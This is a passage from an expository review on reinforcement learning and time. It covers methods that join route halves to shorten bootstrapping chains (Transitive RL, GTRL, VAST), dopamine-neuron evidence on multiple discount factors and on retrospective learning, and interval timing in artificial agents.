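An n-step target divides the length of the chain by a constant. Park, Oberai and colleagues (2025), in *Transitive RL*, look for a greater reduction in tasks where the only aim is to reach a goal as quickly as possible. They give an arrival a reward of 1, so the value of a state s for a goal g is

V(s, g) = γ^d

where d is the smallest number of steps from s to g. If a state w lies on a shortest route between them, the two parts of the route multiply:

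V(s, g) = V(s, w) × V(w, g)

With γ = 0.99, a goal 100 steps away has a value of 0.366, which is the product of the values of the two 50-step halves, 0.605 each. A learner that knows the value of every one-step journey can therefore multiply values to get those of two-step journeys, then four-step and eight-step ones, and reach 1,024 steps after ten rounds, while one-step TD learning needs about a thousand. For a journey of T steps, the number of rounds grows with log T instead of T.

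With a single certain reward of 1, each value specifies a delay, so multiplying the two values amounts to adding two travel times.

The learner does not know in advance which states lie on a shortest route. Any detour makes the product too low, so in principle the learner should try every w and keep the highest product. When the estimates are imperfect, the highest one tends to be too high. Suppose that 100 possible midpoints all have a true product of 0.366, and that the estimates of these products have independent random errors of about 0.05. The highest estimate will typically be about 0.49, which corresponds to a route of 71 steps instead of 100. The learner then uses this overestimate to calculate the values of longer routes.

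Transitive RL limits the problem by using only midpoints between s and g on the same recorded trajectory. It also replaces the strict maximum with a training objective that penalizes estimates below the target more than estimates above it. It picks midpoints at random, which still requires only about log T rounds on average in the ideal case.

On the giant maze, Transitive RL succeeded in 79% of attempts, compared with 3% for one-step TD and 79% for Monte Carlo learning. In the same order, the scores were 97%, 19% and 47% on the 20-button puzzle, and 51%, 13% and 37% on the 24-button puzzle. Park and colleagues left out the eight-cube task because no method without a hierarchy had made real progress on it.

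The maze result shows that bootstrapping was not necessary there. N-step TD learning also matched Transitive RL when the researchers chose the best n for each task. The experiments therefore support shorter chains, but they do not show that halving the route beats a well-chosen n. The clearest practical advantage of Transitive RL is that it does not require choosing n.

### Chance and missing routes

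Transitive RL assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result. Chowdhury, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *GTRL*, show what happens when it doesn't. In their example, a teleporter sends the agent to A or B with equal probability. The goal is one step from A and ten steps from B. With γ = 0.99, the true value of entering the teleporter is

½ × 0.99² + ½ × 0.99¹¹ = 0.938

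The recordings contain a step from the teleporter to A and a step from A to the goal. Transitive RL joins them as if the agent could choose to arrive at A, which gives a value of 0.99² = 0.980. More data would not correct this error, because the rule converges to the value of the luckiest route.

Transitive RL also updates the value of a state only for goals that appear later in the same recording. If one robot walked from the kitchen to the hall and another from the hall to the garden, the program gets no target for the journey from kitchen to garden.

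GTRL solves both problems by bringing back one-step TD learning. A one-step target averages over what can follow an action, so it handles chance correctly, and it works for any pair of state and goal. When the program can also calculate a target from two halves, it uses whichever target is larger. A further correction gives less weight to goals that the agent reached only through a lucky transition.

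In mazes with random teleporters, GTRL succeeded in 42.2% of attempts on average, compared with 32.5% for Transitive RL. It scored 35.2% against 9.8% on tasks that required joining short recordings, and 72.7% against 55.2% on ten standard tasks without randomness. But when no single recording contains both the state and the goal, GTRL still has to rely on one-step updates to combine recordings, which again requires a long chain of estimates.

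### Learning short routes first

Jeon and Lee identify another weakness of Transitive RL. It trains on short and long routes in no particular order, so it may calculate a long route from two halves it has not yet learned. Their program divides each recorded route at its midpoint, then divides the halves, and so on down to single steps. It trains on the single steps first and the whole route last. Because the midpoint is fixed, the program doesn't have to choose among noisy estimates.

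This procedure learns only how long the recorded routes took. To find shortcuts that combine different recordings, the program also trains on n-step targets.

In the giant maze, the program succeeded in 93% of attempts, but in only 18% when it learned long routes before short ones. Splitting the routes at random points lowered the success rate only slightly, from 93% to 92%.

The table shows the success rates that Jeon and Lee report, in percent. The four-cube task had 100 million recorded transitions and the others had a billion.

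| Task | One-step TD | n-step TD | Monte Carlo | SHARSA | Transitive RL | Recursive learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giant maze | 3 | 78 | 79 | 42 | 79 | 93 |
| 20-button puzzle | 19 | 92 | 47 | 90 | 97 | 100 |
| 24-button puzzle | 13 | 53 | 37 | 55 | 51 | 87 |
| Four cubes | 20 | 21 | 1 | 74 | 0 | 37 |
| Eight cubes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 5 |
| Average | 11 | 49 | 33 | 55 | 45 | 64 |

Recursive learning has the highest average, but SHARSA does much better on the cube tasks. Those tasks take fewer steps than the maze, so their difficulty cannot come only from the length of the chain.

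Joining halves also reduces errors less than the logarithm suggests. Suppose a route consists of eight segments whose lengths the learner knows exactly. Adding them one at a time takes seven calculations. Joining them in pairs takes three rounds of four, two and one calculations, which is also seven in total. If each calculation adds an error of up to ε to the estimated length, the worst-case total is 7ε either way. For this reason, the bounds that Jeon and Lee prove for n-step TD and their own method grow at the same rate. Joining halves does reduce the number of successive rounds before information about short routes reaches the long ones.

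This still matters when training time is limited. On a combination lock with 2,048 states, n-step TD misjudged long distances by an average of 9.1 steps. Recursive learning did no better without the ordering, but with it the error stayed close to the 1.8 steps measured on a lock half as long.

### Rewards along the way

Multiplying the values of two halves works only when the sole reward comes at the goal. If a delivery robot earns something at each stop and pays for electricity, the value of a route depends on those earnings and costs as well as on how long the route takes. Transitive RL, GTRL and Jeon and Lee's method do not handle such tasks, but Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning does, because it changes only how far each ordinary TD target extends.

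Zheng, Zhan and Yan (2026), in *Horizon Adaptive Offline Policy Learning via Value Stitching*, extend the idea of joining segments to general rewards. Their program, VAST, estimates G(s, w, k), the discounted reward collected on the way from s to w in exactly k steps. If the agent passes through a state u after i steps, the two parts of the journey add up:

G(s, w, k) = G(s, u, i) + γ^i G(u, w, k − i)

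The program then looks for the later state w and delay k that maximize G(s, w, k) + γ^k V(w). It can use a long step where the recordings contain a good route and a short one where it needs to switch to another recording. A fixed n can fail where such a switch is needed. In a small example grid from Zheng and colleagues, a good first move appears only in a recording that soon runs into a penalty. Three-step targets include the penalty and make the move look bad, although the agent could have changed course before reaching it.

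VAST includes an explicit delay in the estimate again, but uses it to choose how far ahead to bootstrap rather than to time an action. On 30 standard robot tasks, it succeeded in 64% of attempts, compared with 59% for the best alternative. On 20 harder tasks, it scored 12% against 7%, with large differences between training runs. Its formula also selects the best later state that the agent could reach, so with a random teleporter it would have the same problem as Transitive RL, estimating value as if the agent always arrived at the better destination.

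## What dopamine neurons show about discounting and time

Success on robot tasks cannot show which method animals use. Recordings from dopamine neurons in the midbrain provide more direct evidence, because the competing views predict different signals when experimenters change a cue, a delay or the number of unannounced rewards. If the brain runs TD learning with a single discount factor, a longer delay between cue and reward should shrink every neuron's response to the cue by the same proportion. If it uses many discount factors, some responses should shrink much faster than others. If it learns by looking back from rewards, the response to a cue should depend on how often that cue has come before rewards. The proposals for explicit timelines and shorter chains of estimates lead to fewer specific predictions about dopamine.

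### The classic finding

In 1997, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague proposed that dopamine neurons signal a TD error. In the earlier example of a tone followed by juice, the first waiting state is worth 0.729 after training, while the state before the tone is worth about 0 because the tone comes without warning. The tone therefore produces an error of 0.9 × 0.729 = 0.656. Juice that arrives on time produces no error, and missing juice produces an error of −1. Dopamine neurons in trained animals behave in much this way. Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) recount in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* that the neurons respond to cues that predict reward, respond less to expected rewards than to unexpected ones, and become less active when an expected reward fails to arrive. Schultz (2010) writes in *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* that they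 code reward "as it differs from prediction".

*Updating dopamine reward signals* describes a stricter test, in which monkeys worked through a sequence of steps and reward became more likely towards the end. The discounted sum of future rewards was highest in the middle of the sequence, and the dopamine neurons' responses closely followed the TD errors implied by this sum.

The classic dopamine pattern does not establish how the brain handles time. Cone and colleagues' FLEX model produces much the same pattern without any neurons that represent value. Jeong and colleagues argue that a retrospective signal can also resemble a TD error.

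### What several discount factors add

Masset, Tano and colleagues first simulated what a learner would gain from several discount factors in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain* (2025). Their learner moved along a track of 15 states with one reward, whose size and position changed between episodes. It used TD learning to estimate the value of the first state with discount factors of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.99. A separate network then had to answer a question using only those three values. Other learners had fewer distinct factors, such as three copies of 0.9.

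Two of the four questions tested abilities that follow from the Laplace transform: reporting when the reward would come regardless of its size, and reporting its hyperbolically discounted value. The third tested the ability to report the time of the reward before learning had finished. With one discount factor, a low value may mean that the reward is far away or that the learner has met it only a few times. The ratio of two values learned with different discount factors separates these cases. In the chain from A to B to C, the estimate for A after three trials was 0.101, far below its true value of 0.81. A learner with γ = 0.5 and the same learning rate would have an estimate of 0.031. The ratio is 3.24, or (0.9/0.5)², which already gives the correct delay of two steps. This works only if all the estimates start from zero and are updated at the same learning rate.

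In the fourth task, every state also gave a small random reward, and the learner passed along the track only once. It had to estimate the value it would learn for the first state with unlimited experience. A short-sighted value is more reliable when the main reward is near, because it mostly excludes the random rewards beyond it, but only a far-sighted value reflects a main reward that is far away. A learner with several discount factors can estimate the distance and then rely on the appropriate value. Masset and colleagues found a similar benefit in branching mazes and in a simulated moon landing, where the extra discount factors served as auxiliary tasks.

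### Different neurons, different discount rates

To look for such a spread of discount factors in the brain, Masset and colleagues taught eight mice that four odors signaled water after 0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.375 seconds. A green screen came on 1.25 seconds before each odor, so the odor's arrival was not a surprise. The researchers had made the mice's dopamine neurons sensitive to light, so they could confirm that a recorded cell released dopamine. They identified 78 such neurons and analyzed the 50 that responded strongly and consistently enough.

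For each neuron, Masset and colleagues measured the firing rate from 0.1 to 0.4 seconds after the odor and fitted a curve to the responses at the four delays. Some neurons responded strongly only to the odor for the shortest delay, while others' responses declined gradually as the delay grew. Exponential curves fitted better than hyperbolic ones. An earlier study had found hyperbolic discounting in single neurons, but it used the response to unannounced rewards as the measure for zero delay. Masset and colleagues argue that the large response to surprising rewards probably made the curves look hyperbolic.

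The average discount factor was 0.56 per second, with a standard deviation of 0.21. For a neuron with the average factor, a reward 3.75 seconds away would have about 11% of its immediate value. That figure falls to 2% for a factor one standard deviation below the average and rises to 38% for one a standard deviation above. Averaging many neurons with different discount factors could produce hyperbolic choices in the whole animal, as in Kurth-Nelson and Redish's model.

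The researchers then tried to recover the reward times from the neurons' responses. They estimated the discount factors from half of the trials and applied a regularized inverse Laplace transform to the responses in the other half. The recovered times closely matched the true delays. The match disappeared when the researchers shuffled the neurons so that each response was paired with the wrong discount factor. The method was also more accurate than a model with one shared discount factor at the three longer delays, though not at 0.6 seconds. Simulated data with the same number of trials gave about the same accuracy, which suggests that the remaining error came mostly from the small sample.

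This shows that the information is present, but the researchers did the inversion, and the mice may not do anything similar. The neurons' discount factors did not correlate with how the mice's anticipatory licking changed with delay.

### Ramps in virtual reality

As an animal approaches a reward, dopamine activity sometimes rises gradually, although a well-trained animal should have no errors left to signal. A second experiment, with 90 neurons from 13 mice, tested whether differences in discounting could explain this rise. The mice watched a virtual corridor move past at a constant speed and received a reward after 7.35 seconds. In the last few seconds, activity rose in 53 neurons, fell in 32 and showed no clear trend in five.

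In continuous time, with ρ = −ln γ, the TD error before the reward is

rate of change of value − ρ × value

Suppose all neurons share one set of values, which rises from 0.729 to 0.81, 0.9 and 1 as the reward approaches. A neuron with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 has no prediction errors, because the values rise just fast enough to offset its discounting. With γ = 0.95, the errors are 0.041, 0.045 and 0.05, so the neuron's activity ramps up, and with γ = 0.8 they are −0.081, −0.09 and −0.1, so it ramps down. If value does not rise exponentially, neurons with intermediate discount factors can ramp in one direction and then the other, as some of the recorded neurons did.

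Masset and colleagues reproduced the variety of ramps by fitting one value curve for all the neurons and a separate discount factor for each, with an average of 0.42. A model in which each neuron helped to learn its own value fitted similarly well if the neurons shared an expectation of when the reward would come. The ramps therefore do not show whether the brain keeps many separate values, which a learner would need to recover the timeline, or pools the errors to learn a single value.

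The researchers recorded 43 neurons in both tasks on the same day. The neurons' discount-factor ranks in the two tasks had a correlation of 0.45. When the researchers used discount factors estimated in the virtual corridor for the odor analysis, they could still recover the three longer delays better than with shuffled factors. A neuron's discount factor, or at least its rank, thus seems to be partly a property of the cell, although a correlation of 0.45 leaves most of the variation unexplained.

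### A map of reward times and sizes

In *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons*, Sousa, Bujalski and colleagues (2025) looked for information about the size of rewards as well as their timing. *Signatures and Consequences of Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Sousa, 2024) describes the model and an earlier version of the experiment in detail. Each unit in the model has its own discount factor and its own learning rates for positive and negative errors. If a reward is 1 on half of the trials and 0 on the others, a unit that learns three times as fast from positive errors settles at 0.75, and one that learns three times as fast from negative errors settles at 0.25. Together, such units contain information about the range of possible rewards, and their different discount factors contain information about the delays.

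The mice learned that four odors predicted the same amount of water after 0, 1.5, 3 or 6 seconds. A fifth odor predicted a variable amount after 3 seconds, with the same average. Sousa analyzed 43 identified dopamine neurons from six mice and fitted a discount factor and an overall response strength to each neuron. Estimates from two random halves of the trials agreed closely, so the differences between neurons were not just noise. But 29 of the 43 neurons came from only two of the mice, according to the supplement to *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons*.

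Five neurons had discount factors significantly above 1, which would mean they responded more to later rewards. Sousa suspects the cause was too few delays, since three of these neurons had no data for the zero delay. Using a low estimate for the missing response gave factors that did not differ significantly from 1.

Sousa could use 450 milliseconds of dopamine neuron activity after an odor to reconstruct a two-dimensional map of the probability of each reward size at each delay. Earlier work had recovered the range of reward sizes only from responses to the rewards themselves, which came too late to help an animal choose. The useful information came slightly after the first burst of activity. Maps reconstructed from activity 50 to 200 milliseconds after the odor were similar for every odor and resembled the overall mix of rewards in the task.

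When Sousa split the trials by how early the mice began to lick, the reconstructed reward times also differed accordingly. This gives some reason to think that the mice used the timing information, or at least that the neurons' activity and the licking reflected the same expectation. The result does not contradict that of Masset and colleagues, because Sousa compared trials, whereas Masset and colleagues compared the neurons' discount factors with discounting in the mice's licking.

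Sousa then removed either the shortest or the longest delay from the task. If a limited number of neurons encode delays efficiently, they should be most sensitive to the delays that still occur, so discounting should become less steep when only the longer delays remain. The neurons' discount factors shifted as this theory predicts. This result is compatible with Masset and colleagues' finding that discount factors correlate across tasks, provided that the whole population shifts and the neurons roughly keep their order.

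The two studies differ on how steeply dopamine neurons discount future rewards. Campbell and colleagues put the typical discount factor in Sousa's data at about 0.9 per second, compared with 0.56 in Masset and colleagues' data. A reward 3.75 seconds away would keep 67% of its value at the first rate and 11% at the second.

In Sousa's simulations, a mouse choosing between food patches could immediately reweight such a map when it became hungry or had less time before dawn. A learner with a timeline can likewise adjust to a new deadline.

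### A gradient across the striatum

Discount rates may also depend on where dopamine neurons send their signals. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* (Mohebi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) reports measurements of dopamine release in three parts of the rat striatum, which are mainly associated with movement (dorsolateral), cognition (dorsomedial) and motivation (ventral). An unexpected click from a food dispenser caused a brief rise in dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum and a longer one in the ventral striatum. Dopamine also clears faster from dorsal areas, but the researchers doubt that this alone explains the differences.

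One experiment measured how far back in time rewards still influenced reward expectations in three areas of the striatum. Rats poked their noses into ports for food, and the chance of a reward changed without warning between 10% and 90%. Dopamine responses were smaller when recent rewards had been frequent, as a prediction error should be. The period that counted as recent was shortest in the dorsolateral striatum, intermediate in the dorsomedial striatum and longest in the ventral striatum.

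In another task, each tone signaled a 75%, 25% or 0% chance of food a few seconds later. Dorsolateral dopamine hardly responded to the tones, but it responded much less to food after the 75% tone than to unexpected food, so the area had learned to predict the food. Steep discounting can explain both results, because the expected food has little value when the tone begins but much more just before the food arrives.

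The ventral striatum, by contrast, responded to all three tones even after 15 days of training, and its responses to them were slow to diverge. A long horizon could explain this because it includes food from later trials, which will come whichever tone has just sounded. Mohebi and colleagues reproduced the main differences with a recurrent network whose three parts had time constants of 2, 10 and 1,000 seconds, equivalent to discount factors of about 0.61, 0.90 and 0.999 per second. A complete serial compound that covered only the time from tone to food could not explain the slow learning in the ventral striatum, however steep its discounting.

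These results support the idea of many time scales, but in a different arrangement from a single population of neurons that another brain area reads as a timeline. Each part of the striatum might use the time horizon that suits its function. Masset and colleagues did not find that discount factors varied with their electrodes' distance from the midline, though they sampled few positions far from it.

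### A circuit that computes a temporal difference

The studies described so far fit TD equations to the activity of dopamine neurons during a task. Campbell and colleagues instead tested whether the circuit that drives these neurons computes a TD error. Their candidate for the value signal was the activity of D1 neurons, cells in the nucleus accumbens (part of the ventral striatum) named for the type of dopamine receptor they carry.

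The researchers first replaced natural rewards with light that stimulated dopamine fibers in the nucleus accumbens. After an odor had repeatedly preceded this stimulation, dopamine rose at the odor and dipped when the stimulation was omitted. These changes were only about 5% as large as the response to unexpected water. The D1 neurons' response to the odor gradually grew, although they did not respond directly to the dopamine. This is how a value signal should behave, because value reflects the predicted reward rather than the reward itself.

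Next, the researchers stimulated D1 neurons in untrained mice with seven patterns of light. Some were steady pulses of different lengths or frequencies, and others gradually sped up or slowed down. If D1 activity represents value, the TD error without reward should equal the activity's rate of change minus ρ times its level. Dopamine rose when steady stimulation began and dipped when it stopped. During the stimulation, after the initial rise, it stayed below baseline, and further below when the stimulation was stronger. A signal that reflected only change would have returned to baseline, so the negative level indicates discounting.

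A simple version of the calculation gives the present value a weight of γ and subtracts the value one time step earlier with a weight of 1, so the discount factor is the ratio of the first weight to the second. If γ is 0.9 and the input rises from 0 to 1, stays there and then returns to 0, the output is 0.9 at the rise, −0.1 while the input stays at 1, and −1 at the return. Campbell and colleagues found a filter of this kind between the D1 neurons and dopamine, with a fast positive phase and a slower negative one. A model with one such filtering step predicted 81% of the variance in dopamine release in data not used to fit it. Removing the discounting made the predictions substantially worse, and adding more filtering steps did not improve them.

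The filter in the dopamine neurons implied a discount factor of 0.53 per second, close to Masset and colleagues' 0.56. In this account, the balance between the positive and negative phases sets how steeply the animal discounts future rewards. If that balance varied between neurons, it would also produce a range of discount factors, but the circuit study estimated only a typical value.

The circuit also seems to matter for natural rewards. When the researchers temporarily silenced the nucleus accumbens, dopamine neurons responded more to expected water and less to the odor that predicted it. Their response to unexpected water stayed the same.

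This is strong evidence that the brain can compute a TD error, but it doesn't show where the timing of the value signal comes from. The D1 neurons would have to receive information about elapsed time, or change their activity with time in some other way, for the circuit to produce a dip at the right moment.

### Ramps and the gap between trials

Jeong and colleagues propose instead that dopamine marks events whose causes are worth finding. In their 2022 experiments, they gave mice sugar water at random times without any cue, and the mice's dopamine responses to it grew with experience. Simple TD learning predicts that the responses should shrink, because the mice should come to expect rewards in the apparatus and find each one less surprising. A defender of TD learning could reply that the mice were also learning how good the sugar water was.

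The retrospective account predicts that dopamine ramps depend on how often rewards arrive. A learner that receives rewards often should search only the recent past for their causes, so its memory traces should decay quickly. Floeder, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, simulated ANCCR with a trace that falls to 37% of its strength in 0.2 times the average interval between rewards. At one reward every 17 seconds, this takes 3.4 seconds, and a cue that starts two seconds before the reward has a trace about eight times as strong as one that starts nine seconds before. At one reward every 64 seconds, the ratio is only 1.7. If a series of cues leads up to the reward, dopamine should therefore ramp up when rewards are frequent, and much less or not at all when they are rare.

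Mice heard an eight-second tone and received sugar water one second after it ended. The tone either stayed the same or changed steadily in pitch, so that its pitch indicated how close the reward was. The average gap between trials was either 8 or 55 seconds. Nine mice showed dopamine ramps only with the changing tone and the short gap. The ramps appeared on the first day after the gap became shorter, and another nine mice showed the same pattern when the conditions came in a different order. In the condition that produced ramps, a longer gap before a trial led to a weaker ramp on that trial. The mice's anticipatory licking did not explain these differences.

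The result also held when nine mice had to run along a virtual corridor. Dopamine ramped up with gaps of about 8 seconds but not with gaps of about 62 seconds, although the effect took longer to appear after the gap length changed.

ANCCR predicted the effect in advance, but other theories might also account for it, and Floeder and colleagues acknowledge that they did not design the experiment to choose between theories. To explain the effect through discounting, short gaps would have to make discounting steeper if dopamine represents value itself, or less steep if it represents a TD error, since neurons with high discount factors ramp up. There is no obvious reason for either change. Sousa found that discount factors adapt to the delay between cue and reward, but that delay never changed in the experiment with tones. In simulations with short gaps, ANCCR predicted a negative response to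 the start of the tone, but the mice showed a small positive one.

### Extra rewards with and without a cue

The sharpest disagreement is about what happens when rewards also arrive without the usual cue. In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) trained mice with an odor, A, that led to water 75% of the time. Odor A came on 40% of trials, a second odor that never led to water came on 20%, and nothing happened on the remaining 40%. They then added water to 75% of the empty trials. For one group of mice the water came without warning, and for another it followed a new odor, C.

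In both groups, the probability of water was 75% after A and had risen from 0% to 50% on the other trials. A had preceded all of the water before the change and half of it afterwards. Yet only the mice that received the extra water without warning licked less in response to A, and their dopamine responses to A fell much more than those of the other group. Loss of interest in water could not explain these differences, because both groups received the same amount.

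A TD learner can explain the difference because its error at odor A subtracts the value of the moment just before the odor. Extra water without warning can come at any new trial, which makes waiting for a trial more valuable, so A is less of an improvement. If odor C comes before the extra water, the water is still a few seconds away when the trial begins, and discounting reduces what it adds to the value of waiting.

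This explanation depends on how the learner represents the time between trials. Qian and colleagues tried several representations:

| State between trials | Result |
|---|---|
| No state at all | No change in the response to A in either group |
| A complete serial compound that times the gap perfectly | A similar decrease in both groups |
| Microstimuli | No settings that fitted both the odor and the reward responses |
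| A single constant state | The right pattern, but only with steeper discounting than earlier studies had measured |
| A growing belief that the next trial is near | The right pattern with realistic discounting |

The successful model has an early "wait" state and a later "pre-trial" state, and the learner becomes more confident over time that it has reached the second. The mice's licking supported this model. In the group with unannounced water, mice stopped licking in response to the odor that never led to water, then gradually resumed as the next trial approached. Recurrent networks trained with TD errors developed similar states on their own and also reproduced the results. The findings therefore support including time in the state, with approximate timing that fits the uncertainty of the task.

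Qian and colleagues tried about 21,000 combinations of settings for ANCCR, and none produced the difference between the groups, because the retrospective association with A is nearly the same in both.

### The reply: generalization and lost memories

In *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, Jeong and colleagues explain this result by adding generalization between cues to ANCCR, so that water after C helps protect the association with A. As evidence, they note that Qian and colleagues' mice learned about C unusually quickly. The addition is plausible, but they made it after the result, and the original ANCCR did not predict the difference.

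Their own experiments test a prediction the model made from the start. Because ANCCR keeps its stored association when rewards stop, a mouse that has stopped responding to a tone should relearn quickly. If rewards continue without the tone, each reward multiplies the stored association by 1 − α, until little is left.

Mice learned that tones A and B each led to sugar water half the time. One group then heard only A, without reward, until the mice stopped licking. The other group also had rewarded B trials in between the A trials. After both tones had gone unrewarded for a while, the researchers restored the original rewards. The first group relearned A within a few trials. The second group took about as long as it had the first time, and 40% of its mice never resumed licking to A. Suppressing dopamine neurons when the reward arrived on B trials preserved the memory of A, which suggests dopamine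 release at the time of reward was necessary for the memory to be lost.

Simple TD learning cannot explain the rapid relearning in the first group, because A's value should have fallen to zero. Many researchers therefore assume that animals learn a second context in which A has no value, and return to the first context when rewards resume. One such model could also explain the slow relearning in the second group, since the rewarded B trials might keep the mouse in the original context while A lost its value there. To test this, the researchers trained a third group with five days of A alone, followed by several days of rewarded B trials. A's value should have been preserved in the original context before the B trials began, but the mice still relearned A slowly. The recurrent network that had reproduced Qian and colleagues' results also failed to explain the difference between the first two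 groups.

The reply cites another result that is hard for TD learning to explain. Burwell and colleagues prevented the dip in dopamine that occurs when an expected reward fails to arrive, and the animals stopped responding sooner. If the dip is the negative error that lowers a cue's value, the animals should have stopped later without it. In ANCCR, the dip instead keeps the animal from learning that the cue leads to disappointment.

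### An experiment to separate the views

The spread of discount factors rules out a single factor shared across the brain, but it does not rule out retrospective learning. ANCCR's memory traces also decay exponentially. If they decayed at different rates for different neurons, responses to a cue might fall with delay much as Masset and colleagues observed. The classic responses, the ramps and the effects of unannounced rewards also fit more than one theory if supporters of each theory choose suitable states, discount factors or forms of generalization.

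Dopamine followed the TD equation even in Campbell and colleagues' untrained mice, which had no cue or reward from which to look back. That result is harder to explain if animals learn by looking back. Burke and colleagues found that learning was proportional to the time between rewards, which does not follow from TD learning. The two findings are compatible if the circuit computes a TD error and the interval between rewards controls how much the animal learns from it.

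A variation on Qian and colleagues' experiment could distinguish TD learning from retrospective learning with generalization. They point out that, under TD learning, odor C should do less to preserve the response to A if its water comes sooner. At a discount factor of 0.56 per second, water that follows C by three seconds adds 18% as much to the value of waiting as uncued water does. With a half-second delay, it adds 75% as much, so the response to A should fall almost as much as it does without C. If generalization preserves the response to A, the shorter delay should make little difference, because an odor would still precede every drop.

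Recording from neurons with known discount factors would make the test stricter. If each neuron's error reflects its own values, the extra water announced three seconds ahead should still add 46% as much as unannounced water for a neuron with a factor of 0.77, but only 4% as much for one with a factor of 0.35. Neurons with higher factors should therefore lose much more of their response to A than those with lower factors. Generalization between odors gives no reason to expect that pattern.

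## Whether a record of elapsed time improves interval timing in artificial agents

Researchers can set an artificial agent's memory and discount factor, which they cannot do with a mouse, so they can test separately whether a memory of past events improves timing and whether discounting harms it. Most experiments have tested only memory, by comparing agents that remember the past in different ways but share one discount factor, usually 0.98 or 0.99.

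### How researchers test timing

Most tests of *interval timing*, the ability to judge or produce a duration without an external clock, come from animal psychology. In *interval reproduction*, two signals mark an interval, and the agent must wait equally long before it responds. In *interval discrimination*, the agent reports which of two intervals was longer. In *temporal bisection*, it learns one response for a short interval and another for a long one, and researchers then present durations in between. In a *fixed-interval* task, a reward becomes available a set time after a signal, and researchers record when the agent starts trying to get it.

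In principle, an agent that discounts can solve all of these tasks. In discrimination and bisection, outcomes follow right and wrong answers after the same delay, so discounting shrinks both values by the same factor. In reproduction, a response at the wrong time earns nothing, so a correct response is worth more even after its reward is discounted.

Discounting can affect when an agent responds if the task accepts a range of times. Suppose the agent must reproduce a 100-step interval and any response within 20% counts as correct. At γ = 0.99, a correct response after 80 steps is worth 0.45, compared with 0.37 after 100 steps. An agent with a perfect clock should therefore respond after 80 steps.

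In a fixed-interval task, an agent can try for the reward on every step from the start and get it as soon as it becomes available. This maximizes the discounted return for any interval, even if the agent does not know how long the interval is, so collecting the reward promptly is not evidence of timing.

### Clocks that agents develop in training

In *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents* (2019), Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues trained agents to reproduce intervals of 0.17 to 1.67 seconds. Each agent watched a simulated screen and responded by moving its gaze to a target. One agent had an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network designed to retain information over many steps. This agent learned the task almost perfectly and could also reproduce intervals it had not met in training. The LSTM's activity rose steadily during the interval and then fell, returning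 to its starting level when it was time to respond.

An agent without recurrence also learned the task, though more slowly and less accurately. It measured the interval with its own gaze, which followed a fixed path across the screen after the first signal and switched at the second signal to another path that led to the target. The direction of its gaze showed how much time had passed, so the agent's own movements put elapsed time into the state. Rats trained to time an interval have also developed fixed sequences of movements.

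Deverett and colleagues then shortened the stretches of experience used for reinforcement learning updates from 100 steps to ten. The agent without recurrence did much worse, but the recurrent agent did not, although most of the intervals were far longer than ten steps. Errors up to 100 steps later could still train its memory. Both agents used a discount factor of 0.99, so discounting did not prevent accurate timing.

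An agent with a ready-made temporal basis can also learn to classify intervals. Lourenco and colleagues' simulated robot, which used TD learning with microstimuli, correctly classified very short and very long intervals but often misjudged those near the boundary, as mice do.

### A memory with compressed time

Kabir and colleagues tested whether a built-in record of the past works better than one the agent has to learn. Their built-in record is the row of logarithmically spaced memory units that some researchers use to build future timelines. Eight units cover delays from 1 to 1,000 steps, each tuned to a delay about 2.7 times as long as the one before. Training changes the network that reads these units but not the units themselves.

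Logarithmic spacing turns a change of speed into a shift along the row. Suppose the units are tuned to delays of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 steps. Two events that happened four and eight steps ago mainly activate the third and fourth units. If everything happens at half the speed, the events lie eight and 16 steps back, and they activate the fourth and fifth units in the same pattern. In general, if each unit's delay is b times the previous one's, stretching time by a factor of a moves the pattern by

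log a / log b

units. For the agents' memory, doubling all the intervals moves the pattern by about 0.7 units. In a row with one unit per step, doubling would instead spread the pattern over twice as many units.

Kabir and colleagues compared this memory with an LSTM and a simple recurrent network on four kinds of task. In the first, agents classified an interval as short or long, either from a simple signal or from camera images in a simulated maze. In the second, they compared two intervals. In the third, they had to remember a stimulus during a delay and indicate whether the next one matched, which tests memory more than timing. In the fourth, they reproduced an interval.

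For the first three kinds of task, the researchers trained new agents at several time scales without changing any other settings. The intervals to classify lasted 30 to 48 steps at the shortest scale and 300 to 480 at the longest. Agents with the compressed memory learned every task well, and about equally fast at each scale. The other agents' learning speed depended on the scale, and they failed to learn the maze version.

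In the reproduction task, each agent trained on ten intervals from 10 to 100 steps, and a response counted as correct if it was within 20% of the right time. The table shows the percentage of correct responses after different amounts of training. The last column covers nine intervals that the agents did not train on, from 15 to 95 steps.

| Memory and training trials | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps | Average, trained intervals | Average, new intervals |
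|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed, 25,000 | 80 | 50 | 20 | 61 | 56 |
| Compressed, 50,000 | 80 | 70 | 90 | 85 | 77 |
| Compressed, 100,000 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 85 | 76 |
| LSTM, 25,000 | 100 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 17 |
| LSTM, 50,000 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 19 | 14 |
| LSTM, 100,000 | 100 | 20 | 10 | 29 | 21 |

The LSTM learned the shortest interval quickly but made little progress on the longer ones. The compressed memory improved across most of the range, but its results varied widely between runs and it was right only 20% of the time at 15 steps. The comparison shows a difference in learning speed, not in what the networks can eventually learn. Deverett and colleagues' LSTM had learned a similar task almost perfectly, and Kabir and colleagues acknowledge that their LSTM might do the same with much longer training.

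Another experiment used agents with added layers that recognize a pattern wherever it appears along the row of memory units. The researchers trained these agents at one speed for about 100,000 trials, then made everything in the task last two or four times as long. The agents classified the intervals perfectly without further training, while agents with a simple recurrent network failed. These agents learned from Monte Carlo returns, so the result comes from the memory rather than TD learning.

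With the added layers, the agent's memory gives it almost the same output when every duration in a trial doubles. The agent can learn relationships between durations, but it may not be able to press a key exactly three seconds after a tone if other events in the trial also change speed.

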